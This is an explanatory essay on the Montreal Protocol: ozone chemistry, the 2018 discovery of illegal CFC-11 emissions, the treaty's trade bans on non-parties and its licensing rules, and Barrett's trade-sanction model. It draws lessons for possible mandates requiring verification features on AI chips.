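# The Montreal Protocol's trade bans on non-parties and the illegal CFC-11 emissions, with their lessons for AI hardware rules

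## The ozone treaty, CFC-11 and the comparison with AI chips

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force on 1 January 1989, and every state has since ratified it. The treaty bans its members, called Parties, from trading these gases with states that have not joined, called non-parties. This ban may explain why every state joined.

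The treaty's history also includes a serious breach. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that somebody was still releasing newly made CFC-11, a gas whose production for uses that release it should have ended worldwide in 2010. Later work traced much of it to eastern China. Both parts of this history bear on whether governments could require certified safety features in AI chips, when some states may refuse to take part and others may take part and cheat.

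### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, according to Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero in *Expanding the Watch* (2026), an article from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to an online guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). That small amount absorbs all of the Sun's most damaging ultraviolet radiation (UV-C) and part of the next band (UV-B). UV-B raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts in people and harms crops.

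CFCs reach the ozone layer slowly, in steps that NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* sets out. Near the ground the gases react with almost nothing and do not dissolve readily in rain, so they accumulate, and winds spread them around the globe. Air motions eventually carry them up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine. Most of the chlorine soon ends up in "reservoir" gases such as hydrogen chloride, which leave ozone alone. A small share remains as single chlorine atoms (Cl) or chlorine monoxide (ClO), and these do the damage in a two-step cycle:

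Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. A single chlorine atom typically destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas and drops out of the cycle.

The process runs much faster over Antarctica. In the extreme cold of polar winter, reactions on the surfaces of high clouds turn nearly all the reservoir gases back into reactive chlorine. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine can destroy 2 to 3 per cent of the ozone a day, creating the ozone hole. The destruction ends only when stratospheric air sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes the chlorine out.

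Ozone needed a treaty because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere before they do harm, so a tonne of CFC-11 damages the same ozone layer whichever country releases it. A country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the full cost and received a small part of the benefit, while one that kept using them would still have benefited from other countries' cuts. The damage is also slow to undo. NOAA gives CFC-11 an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, the time in which about 63 per cent of a release breaks down, so more than a third of any CFC-11 that escaped in 2010 will still be in the air in 2062.

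### CFC-11 and the gas held in foam

CFC-11 is trichlorofluoromethane (CCl₃F), which has three chlorine atoms per molecule. Scientists use it as the reference for rating ozone-destroying chemicals. A gas's ozone depletion potential is the ozone loss caused by a given mass of it, divided by the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 scores 1 by definition, while HCFC-22, a refrigerant common in home air conditioners, scores 0.038.

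Industry used CFCs as refrigerants, spray-can propellants and solvents for cleaning metal and electronic parts. CFC-11 was used mainly to blow insulating foam, which it suited because it boils at about 24°C, just above room temperature. Manufacturers mixed the liquid into the ingredients of a plastic such as polyurethane. The ingredients gave off heat as they reacted, which boiled the CFC-11 into millions of small bubbles, and the plastic set around them. In the rigid foam used in walls and refrigerators, most of the bubbles are sealed, and the gas inside them improves the insulation because it conducts heat less well than air.

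This is also why the gas stays in the panel for so long. It can leave an intact panel only by seeping through one cell wall after another, often behind a facing of metal or board. A panel may remain in a building for decades. Demolition or shredding breaks cells open and releases gas sooner.

A *bank* is gas that has been made but has not yet escaped. CFC banks are large. *Emissions of several ozone-depleting chemicals are larger than expected*, a research summary on climatechange.ie, attributes much of current CFC emissions to old foam and cooling equipment. Earlier analyses had concluded that the banks were too small to matter much, so policymakers left them in place.

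A bank makes violations harder to detect, because CFC-11 legally continues to leak from it long after production stops. NOAA estimates that global emissions in 2020, ten years after the final deadline, were between 36 and 58 gigagrams (a gigagram, Gg, is 1,000 tonnes). That total alone doesn't show how much of the gas was newly made, but the trend in emissions is more informative. For example, a hypothetical bank of 1,000 Gg that loses 3 per cent of its contents each year would release 30 Gg in the first year, 29.1 Gg in the second and about 22 Gg in the eleventh. With no new production, emissions should fall gradually as the bank empties. If they rise, either people are breaking up old foam much faster than before or somebody is making more CFC-11.

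### How the Protocol works

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much CFC each country produces and consumes, but not how much it emits. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, imported 2,000 and exported 5,000 would have consumed 7,000 tonnes, regardless of how much had reached the air. Production and trade are much easier to count than leaks from millions of refrigerators.

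The treaty's definition of production excludes any amount that an approved technology destroys, any amount used up entirely as feedstock (an ingredient in making another chemical), and recycled gas. A chemical under the treaty's limits, called a controlled substance, stops being one when it is inside a manufactured product. The CFC-11 in an insulating panel counted towards some country's total in the year a factory made the chemical, but the limits have not applied to it since, and they do not cover any of the bank.

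The CFC limits for industrialised countries began in 1989 with a freeze at the 1986 level, then fell to a quarter of that level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of CFCs and halons (related gases used in fire extinguishers) could delay its compliance by ten years. The treaty still distinguishes Article 5 countries from the rest. A meeting in London in 1990 set 2000 as the end date for CFCs, and the ten-year delay gave Article 5 countries until 2010. Industrialised countries later brought their own date forward to 1996.

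Their factories could still make some CFCs after 1996 to supply the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries. That allowance shrank in stages from 2003 and also reached zero in 2010. From 1 January 2010, no Party could lawfully make CFC-11 for foam. Production was still allowed only for feedstock and for any uses that the Parties jointly agreed were essential.

The system depends on what governments report. Article 7 requires each Party to report its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance to the treaty's secretariat within nine months of the end of each year, with separate figures for feedstock and amounts destroyed. Parties must also license all imports and exports of these substances. If the figures show a breach, the matter goes to an Implementation Committee. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes the committee's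 task as finding an amicable solution and bringing the country back into compliance. Another Party, the secretariat or the country in difficulty itself can start the compliance procedure.

The figures are national totals that each government compiles about its own industry. A government will leave a secret plant out of its total if it does not know about the plant or prefers to hide it, and the reported number will be the same in either case.

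The other support is a Multilateral Fund, which since 1990 has paid the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries, meaning the extra expense of complying, for example when a foam factory changes to a different blowing agent. Industrialised Parties contribute on the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues, and the two groups of countries have balanced representation on the committee that runs the Fund. Under the treaty, an Article 5 country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply, because it has not received adequate finance or technology, may notify the secretariat. The other Parties then cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met and considered its case. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the Parties agreed in November 2026 on US$695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried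 over.

The Parties can change the Protocol in two ways. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they adopt an *adjustment*. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the others, and the result binds every Party, including those that voted against it. To add new chemicals, they have to *amend* the treaty. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a state can be a Party to the 1987 Protocol and a non-party to a later amendment. The first four of the five amendments reached universal ratification in 2014, according to the WTO. The fifth, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. Some states have yet to ratify it.

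By most measures the treaty has worked. Parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment, co-sponsored by the WMO, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes this to unusual weather, and its scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

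### Getting states to join and catching members that cheat

A treaty of this kind can fail in two ways. Some states may decline to join, and production can move to them. Or states may join, but the banned activity may continue inside their borders, with or without the government's knowledge.

The trade ban makes it more expensive for a state to stay outside the Protocol, because a non-party can't buy from the Parties or sell to them. But the ban applies based on a state's legal status, so it does nothing about a secret factory in a country that has already ratified.

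The illegal CFC-11 emissions were a case of cheating within the treaty's membership. The Protocol reached universal ratification in 2009, so when the emissions were discovered in 2018, there were no non-parties to blame or exclude. Air sampling revealed the emissions, which the reported data had not shown. Such sampling would not have helped recruit countries to the treaty, because a non-party that made CFC-11 openly would have broken no promise, however clearly its emissions were measured.

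Participation and compliance affect each other. If a government can join, keep its access to trade and quietly let production continue, it gives up very little by joining, and a full list of ratifications is weaker evidence of behaviour than it seems. Evidence that the trade ban persuaded states to join is therefore not evidence that they complied. The ban may also have succeeded in getting them to join even if a large breach is later discovered.

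A *hardware mandate* for AI would face both problems. It would forbid anyone to make, sell or run AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and operate large AI models, unless the chips carry a certified safety or verification feature. Such a feature might let an inspector confirm where a chip is or what kind of work it has been doing. If some states stay out, firms there can make, buy or run chips without the feature, and a developer that finds certified chips slow or intrusive has a reason to move its work abroad. Policy analysts call this leakage. Inside the member states, a company or the government itself could conceal violations by filling a building with uncertified chips and leaving them out of its reports.

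## What the trade rules against non-parties say

Article 4 of the Protocol contains the rules on trade with non-parties. The 1987 version is short. Later amendments lengthened it, mostly by repeating the same bans for each new group of chemicals, and closed a large gap in the original rule on exports.

### The bans on the chemicals

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required each Party to ban imports of controlled substances from any non-party within one year of the treaty's entry into force. The amended version, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gives the deadline as 1 January 1990. The ban covered five CFCs, including CFC-11, and three halons.

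The 1987 rule on exports was much weaker. From 1 January 1993, it barred Article 5 countries from exporting controlled substances to non-parties, but industrialised Parties, which made most of the world's CFCs, could still export to them.

Exports to non-parties faced only an accounting penalty. From 1993, a Party could no longer subtract them when it calculated its consumption. The country in the earlier example, which consumed 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 after exporting 5,000, would have a consumption of 12,000 tonnes if all its exports went to non-parties. Every tonne it sold to them would count against its own limit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries, reviewed these rules after ten years in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). According to the review, the penalty gave exporting countries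 a reason to persuade their customers to join.

The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this with a flat ban. Every Party that accepted the amendment had to stop exporting the original CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1 January 1993. From 1990 through 1992, a non-party could buy CFCs from Parties but could not sell to them, and after that it could do neither. Article 4 does not stop non-parties from trading with each other.

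### Products, technology and subsidies

The bans on chemicals do not apply to a refrigerator containing CFCs, because gas inside a product no longer counts as a controlled substance. Paragraph 3, which deals with such goods, required the Parties to list products containing the original CFCs and halons, and then to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties.

The list, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D*, has six entries:

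- air conditioning units for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, freezers, air conditioners and similar equipment
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers (part-made plastics, used for example in making foam)

A refrigerator is on the list if its cooling circuit or insulating foam contains CFCs, but a family moving house can bring one with them.

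The list took effect on 27 May 1992, and Parties had a year from then to impose the ban. A Party could opt out by objecting, and Singapore partly did. In a notice reproduced in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adoption of Annex D* (1993), Singapore accepted the ban for aerosols and for refrigeration equipment other than household refrigerators and freezers, and said it was still studying the rest.

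The Parties never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producing countries had joined, according to the OECD, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any product ban could start.

The product ban covers imports only, so a Party may still sell CFC refrigerators to a non-party. In 1997, African governments asked for export controls on similar trade between Parties because they were receiving used refrigerators and other equipment that kept them dependent on CFCs. The Parties adopted only a recommendation.

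The most ambitious proposal concerned products made with CFCs but no longer containing any. In the 1980s, manufacturers used CFCs in many ways, such as cleaning circuit boards and flash-freezing food. Paragraph 4 required the Parties to decide within five years whether they could feasibly ban or restrict imports of such products from non-parties. In 1993, their expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reported that a laboratory could detect traces of the chemical in some goods, but only at high cost, and that no test would work for others, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Each item also accounted for very little CFC, so the panel concluded that the cost of testing greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

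The Parties accepted this advice in *Decision V/17*. They agreed that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals. They could in principle still revive the idea. Until that decision, an electronics manufacturer in a non-party state had to consider that it might lose its main export markets.

The rules on technology are softer. Under paragraph 5, each Party "shall discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making or using controlled substances. The amended wording adds "to the fullest practicable extent" but still doesn't ban these exports. Paragraph 6 is firmer but narrower, in that Parties must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party *produce* controlled substances. A government could not insure the sale to a non-party of a factory that made CFCs, but could apparently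 insure the sale of one that only used them. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and technology for developing alternatives, so the Parties could still help a non-party give up CFCs.

### The exemption for non-parties that comply

Paragraph 8 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the Parties determines that the state fully complies with the Protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and if the state has submitted data to show it. The 1987 exemption covered only imports from the non-party, and the London Amendment extended it to exports. Complying with Article 4 means applying the bans to other non-parties, which prevents the exempted state from becoming a route around them.

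This makes the ban a penalty for non-compliance. Once the Parties have approved its data, a state that has declined to ratify can trade normally if it keeps its use of CFCs within the limits and reports its figures. If it lets its use grow, it is cut off. A government with a political or constitutional objection to joining can therefore keep its trade by meeting the same requirements as members.

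The Parties used the exemption from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from that date until its membership took effect. Under *Decision IV/17C*, other states could get a provisional exemption by declaring their compliance and sending data by 31 March 1993. The provisional exemption lifted only the export bans, so these states regained access to chemicals from Parties.

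At the end of that year, the Parties extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were still completing their ratification of the London Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/3* required each of them to send new data by 31 March 1994 showing that it had complied throughout 1993. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the Implementation Committee considered data from 22 states seeking exemption and accepted 13.

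The exemption is an imperfect test of behaviour, however. The committee relied on governments' self-reported figures, and Victor found that it had not tried to check the accuracy of any data, although it had the power to. Non-parties also face a harsher penalty for exceeding the limits. They lose their trade under Article 4, while a Party goes before the Implementation Committee and can usually keep trading.

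The exemption was also less generous to developing countries than membership. It requires compliance with the limits in Article 2, but the ten-year delay is in Article 5 and applies only to Parties. Under a literal reading, a developing country outside the treaty would have had to stop consuming CFCs in 1996 to keep its exemption, rather than in 2010 as a Party.

### A refrigerator maker in 1993

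Suppose a company in a non-party state makes household refrigerators. It uses CFC-11 to blow the insulating foam and CFC-12, another of the original five CFCs, as the refrigerant. Its government has no exemption, and all its foreign suppliers and customers are in countries that have accepted the amended Article 4.

From 1 January 1993, the company can no longer buy either gas from these suppliers, because paragraph 2 bans the export. Under the 1987 wording, a supplier in an industrialised country could still have sold to it, but the sale would have counted against that country's own limit. The company can still buy steel, motors and compressors. If it orders a new foam-blowing machine, the supplier's government should discourage the sale under paragraph 5 but does not have to block it. If the company decides to make its own CFCs, paragraph 6 prevents foreign governments from offering new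 credit or insurance for the plant. Under paragraph 7, it can freely buy machines that recover and recycle CFCs, and foreign governments can subsidise the sale.

The company's export sales suffer next. By 27 May 1993, Parties that accepted the product list have to ban its refrigerators under paragraph 3. It can still sell them in other non-party states and in Singapore, which excluded household refrigerators from its ban. It cannot make up for the lost sales by selling surplus CFCs to Parties, because paragraph 1 has blocked such sales since 1990.

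If it changes both the refrigerant and the foam so that its refrigerators contain no controlled substances, paragraph 3 no longer applies and it can sell to its old markets again. This is true even if it still cleans the metal parts with a CFC solvent, because the Parties never adopted a ban under paragraph 4. The solvent would still have to come from somewhere other than a Party.

The company might also get CFCs at home or from another non-party state. It would then still have its raw materials, but the trade ban would cut it off from most of its foreign customers. The ban therefore hurts a non-party more when more countries have joined and when the non-party cannot supply itself.

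### A new ban with each amendment

An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so paragraph 9 defines "non-party" separately for each chemical. The term includes any state that has not accepted the limits "in effect for that substance".

The Parties confirmed this shortly before the first export bans began. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17A*, they agreed that the ban on exporting the original CFCs and halons would apply only to states outside the 1987 Protocol. A state that had ratified the Protocol but not the London Amendment could still buy CFC-11, but from 10 August 1993 it could not buy carbon tetrachloride from Parties to that amendment. Since carbon tetrachloride is used to make CFCs, this could also affect a country that made its own CFCs.

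| Chemicals | Agreement that limits them | Start of the trade ban against non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs and three halons | 1987 Protocol | Imports 1 January 1990, exports 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | London Amendment, 1990 | August 1993 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992 | Within a year of the 1997 amendment's entry into force |
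| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992, and Beijing Amendment, 1999 | 1 January 2004, or 1 January 2013 for Article 5 countries |
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | 1 January 2033 |

Industry adopted HCFCs as less harmful substitutes for CFCs, but it was legally unclear which states were non-parties for HCFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment limited HCFC consumption, and the Beijing Amendment added production limits and the trade ban. A state that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment might or might not have been a non-party. The status of Article 5 countries was also unclear, because their own HCFC limits were not due to start until 2016 and they could hardly have refused measures that were not yet "in effect" for them.

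The Parties settled both points in 2003, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3*. An industrialised state that had not accepted both amendments would count as a non-party from 1 January 2004, but it got a grace period if it promised to ratify and submitted data showing compliance. Article 5 countries would not count as non-parties until their own limits began. When the Parties later brought those limits forward to 2013, they moved the trade ban to the same date in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/9*.

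Several states then needed the exemption in paragraph 8. The Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions for Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan. *Decision XXIV/2* (2012) covered Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated its import rules in 2014, only four Article 5 countries were still outside the Beijing Amendment, according to its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014): Kazakhstan, Libya, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia. None had an exemption, so the ban on HCFC trade applied to all four.

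For HFCs, the Parties allowed much more time. The British government's edition of the text, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), shows that the amendment came into force on 1 January 2019, but its ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 1 January 2033. Until then, a state that stays out of the amendment can keep trading HFCs with everyone. By 2033 every group of countries will have started reducing its HFCs, including the Article 5 countries with the latest schedule, whose first cut is due in 2032. The ban also requires at least 70 ratifications, a condition already met when the WTO described the amendment, since all but 50 Parties had ratified it by then.

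### Smuggling and the licensing system

Article 4 controls trade between Parties and non-parties, but the illegal trade that worried governments in the 1990s was largely among Parties. It arose from the different deadlines for rich and poor countries. When the deadline for industrialised countries passed, people there still owned millions of refrigerators and air conditioners that needed refilling. Article 5 countries could still legally make CFCs, and Russia was making them in breach of its deadline.

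Smugglers could disguise their CFCs as part of the large legal trade. Recycled CFCs did not count towards a country's limits, so a trader could label new CFCs as recycled. Victor reports that the US Customs Service found import papers falsified this way. A trader could also declare that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sell it there. The OECD cites a remark in *The Economist* that, for a time, "only cocaine had more street value than CFCs" in Miami, and an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year.

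The Parties responded in 1997 with two additions to the treaty. The first, *Article 4A*, applies to a Party that cannot stop producing a chemical after its deadline. That Party must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of the chemical, except for destruction. It can no longer export new gas by labelling it as recycled, and it has to use its recycled gas at home, which should reduce its need for new production.

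The second addition, Article 4B, requires each Party to license all imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. The requirement took effect in 2000 or three months after the amendment came into force, whichever was later, with extra time for developing countries on HCFCs and methyl bromide. Licences give officials in the exporting and importing countries records to compare. If one country licensed exports of 500 tonnes to a neighbour that recorded only 300 tonnes of imports, the other 200 tonnes would need explaining.

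The licensing system is weaker than some governments wanted. An exporter does not have to wait for the importing country's consent, and the treaty does not declare unlicensed trade illegal, so enforcement depends on national law. The Parties also rejected a proposal to extend the Protocol's main penalty, the ban on trade with non-parties, to any Party that failed to set up a licensing system. Licensing covers only imports and exports, so a secret factory that sells CFC-11 to foam makers in the same country never needs a licence.

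### Whether the ban is compatible with world trade law

A ban on trade with only some countries appears to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, which the WTO administers. Article I of the GATT requires a member to treat every other member's products as well as it treats the same products from any other country. Article XI forbids most import and export bans, and Article XIII requires any restrictions to apply to all countries alike. A Party that accepted HCFCs from one WTO member but refused them from another because the second had not ratified an amendment could breach all three articles.

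The defence would rest on Article XX, which lists general exceptions. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures that relate to conserving an exhaustible natural resource and go together with limits on domestic production or consumption. Paragraph (d), on measures needed to enforce other lawful rules, might also apply. Whichever paragraph applies, the article's opening words also bar disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

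The OECD takes no position on how a case would end but sets out several points in the Protocol's favour. The ozone layer is an exhaustible resource, and its loss harms health. The Parties based their measures on international scientific and economic assessments, and most of the world had agreed to them. The trade bans also accompany strict limits on the Parties' own industries. The exemption in paragraph 8 helps most with the opening test, because it lets a Party argue that it distinguishes between countries by their conduct rather than their treaty membership.

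A complaining state could argue that the trade bans were not "necessary" because financial aid was an alternative. GATT panels had held that a measure failed this test if a government could reasonably have used one that interfered less with trade. Paragraph (g) would be easier for the Protocol's defenders to satisfy, since it requires only that the measure relate to conservation.

The complainant might do better with the opening test. Between 1986 and 1994, before the Protocol's limits for Article 5 countries began, China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95 per cent, according to figures the OECD reproduces. A developing country outside the treaty with the same growth would have lost its trade with the Parties. The defenders would reply that conditions in the two countries were not the same, because China had accepted a deadline for stopping. That is a good answer for developing countries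 that are keeping to their schedules, but it is less convincing for a Party like Russia, which missed its deadline and did not face the Article 4 ban.

A non-party could also argue that the Protocol should not reduce its rights under the GATT, because it never agreed to the Protocol. The OECD notes that the rules on interpreting treaties refer to other international law that applies "in the relations between the parties". The non-party would probably have to bring its case at the WTO, since the ozone treaties' dispute procedure is for their members.

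As of 1997, according to the OECD, no state had brought such a case, even though there had been more potential complainants in the early years. The 24 non-parties remaining then had about 120 million people in total, and none produced or consumed significant amounts of these chemicals. The question could come up again in 2033, when the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties takes effect. Since HFCs do not destroy ozone, a government defending that ban would have to argue that it protects the climate.

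## Why a trade ban can make joining worthwhile

The refrigerator maker's losses grew as more of its customers' governments joined the Protocol. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, built a theory of treaty membership on this effect. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, argued that a believable threat to cut off trade could bring every country into an agreement, provided the agreement took effect only once it had enough members. If the threat worked, no country would have to restrict trade. In his 2003 book, *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett counted the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reduced the theory to a short model and tested it on students in a laboratory.

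### Why countries stay out without a ban

Suppose there are ten equal countries. A country that gives up CFCs loses 5, and the benefit to the ozone layer is worth 1 to each of the ten, including the country that acted, so its net loss is 4.

If all ten give up CFCs, each pays 5 and receives 10, so each ends up 5 better off than if nobody had acted. But a country that stays out while the other nine give up CFCs receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is 4 better off staying out. All ten governments can see this, so they all stay out and nobody gains. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and a country that benefits from others' efforts without contributing a free rider.

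A court could hold people within a country to an agreement to contribute. In a 1999 conference paper, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett points out that no similar body has authority over states, and that states may also decline to sign. A treaty therefore has to make joining worthwhile for each government.

### Ten countries and a tipping point

Now suppose that each country gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and that treaty members ban trade with non-members. Members can still trade with each other, and so can non-members.

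Let *k* be the number of the other nine countries that have joined. A country that joins pays the net cost of 4 and loses its trade with the 9 − *k* countries still outside. A country that stays out loses its trade with the *k* members. It gets the benefit of other countries' cuts either way, so those benefits do not affect the choice. Joining pays if

4 + (9 − *k*) < *k*

which is true when *k* is greater than 6.5, or in whole countries, when at least seven others have joined. Without the ban, the comparison is always a loss of 4 against a loss of 0, and joining never pays.

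| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from joining with a transfer of 2 | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Having no members is a stable outcome, because the first country to join would lose 13. Full membership is also stable, because a country that left would save 4 but lose 9. The tipping point is seven members, when each of the three remaining countries does better by joining. At exactly seven, a member would still do slightly better by leaving, because it has only six fellow members and would lose 6 outside the treaty, against 7 inside it. Once an eighth country joins, no member gains by leaving.

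The OECD calls this growing pressure on the Protocol's non-parties an "accelerator factor".

Barrett and Dannenberg give a general formula. If there are *N* countries, free riding saves a country *F*, and the trade at stake with each other country is worth *T*, joining pays once the number of other members exceeds

(*N* − 1)/2 + *F*/(2*T*)

In the example, the tipping point is 4.5 + 2, or 6.5. The first term is half the number of other countries, so the tipping point is always more than half of them. This makes staying out the safer choice for a government that cannot predict what others will do. If it thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, it should expect 4.5 of them to join. Joining would then cost it 8.5 on average, and staying out would cost it 4.5. All ten governments could prefer that everyone join and still be afraid to go first.

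A transfer of 2 to each country that joins halves the net cost, and joining is then worthwhile once six others have joined. Ten equal countries would gain nothing by paying one another, so transfers make more sense between rich and poor countries, as with the Multilateral Fund. Transfers also create a new problem, because each rich country would like the others to pay. Barrett argues that payments alone add almost nothing to the cooperation a treaty can enforce, but that they make the threat of a ban fairer to countries that would otherwise bear the cost of a policy they had little interest in.

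### The entry-into-force rule

Even with the ban, countries have a reason not to join first. In the example, each of the first seven countries to join would be worse off than if it had waited. Article 16 of the Protocol dealt with this by delaying everyone's obligations. The treaty could not come into force until at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances.

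Suppose the ten countries set their threshold at seven. Signing early no longer carries a risk, because a government that signs is committed to nothing until six others have signed too. If too few sign, it keeps its CFCs and its trade. If seven sign, the treaty takes effect, the other three have a reason to join, and all ten end up better off than without a treaty.

The threshold can't be too low or too high. With a threshold of five, each member would lose 9 by staying and only 4 by leaving, and outsiders would have no reason to join. With a threshold of ten, any one country could block the treaty.

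The Protocol's threshold was based on consumption as well as the number of states. This fits the theory, because a non-party's losses depend on the size of the markets closed to it. Eleven small states could have met a head count without putting pressure on anybody. The OECD reproduces 1986 figures for CFC and halon consumption in the European Community and 19 individual countries. They add up to about 1.15 million tonnes, weighted by ozone depletion potential, and the United States and the European Community together account for 62 per cent. If either had refused to ratify, almost every other large user would have had to ratify to reach two thirds of consumption.

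Barrett and Dannenberg go further and say that the Protocol's minimum was set with reference to the tipping point. The rule works as their model requires, but negotiators in 1987 could hardly have calculated the tipping point, because they did not know what compliance would cost. Most industries expected substitutes to be expensive.

The laboratory experiment gives some direct evidence on thresholds. In its main part, 400 students at two German universities played in groups of five. In each round, a student could contribute to a public good or save the cost of contributing. The groups also voted on whether to link the public good to trade, which would end trade between contributors and non-contributors. In some groups, one vote was enough to introduce the link. In others, the number of votes had to reach the tipping point, and the students who had voted for the link then had to contribute.

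| Trade at stake, against a free-riding gain of 3 | One vote enough | Threshold at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 of 20 groups tried the link and 15 coordinated well | 19 of 20 tried it and almost all coordinated well |
| 4 | All 20 tried it and fewer than half coordinated well | Three quarters tried it and coordinated well |

The experiment's rules guaranteed part of the threshold's success, since students who voted for the link could not then refuse to contribute. The voting is more informative. Groups with a threshold were slower to try the link, but their support for it grew over time, while support wavered in groups where one vote was enough. A game among five students for a few cents a point is very different from a treaty negotiation, but the results suggest that a ban without a threshold is risky when the trade at stake is worth only slightly more than the gain from free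 riding.

The Kigali Amendment's trade ban has a separate threshold of 70 ratifications. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, this structure makes it in every country's interest to ratify. Under Barrett's model, ratifying is in a country's interest only if it would otherwise lose more in trade than it would spend on complying.

### Leakage and the credibility of the threat

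A ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Suppose nine of the ten countries have joined. Under the ban, the tenth country loses 9 and each member loses 1. If the tenth expects the members to back down to protect their own trade, it can stay out and expect to lose nothing.

Barrett argues that leakage made the Protocol's threat to ban trade believable. When production moves to non-members, members lose business and the ozone layer gains little. A ban prevents some of this. Suppose each member would lose 2 to competitors in the tenth country if trade stayed open, but only 1 if it imposed a ban. It would then want the ban even if this had no chance of persuading the tenth country to join. If each member would lose only 0.5 from leakage, the threat would not be believable, at least from a government that considered only its own immediate gains and losses.

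Leakage thus discourages a country from acting alone, but once a large group has formed, it gives the group a reason to ban trade with non-members.

The Protocol's consumption limits already prevented the simplest form of leakage, where a chemical company moves to a non-party and ships CFC-11 back to its old customers. But those limits did not cover finished products, so without the ban on listed products, a refrigerator company could have moved to a non-party and sold any number of CFC refrigerators back to the Parties. The OECD found very few documented cases of producers relocating to escape the rules, although it credits all the measures that widened membership, including the Fund. The ban could not stop a non-party's industry from growing to supply that country's own population.

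Harsher threats can be less believable. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares two ways of punishing a country that breaks its commitments. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the previous presidential election. Europe had strong reasons to carry out its threat, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

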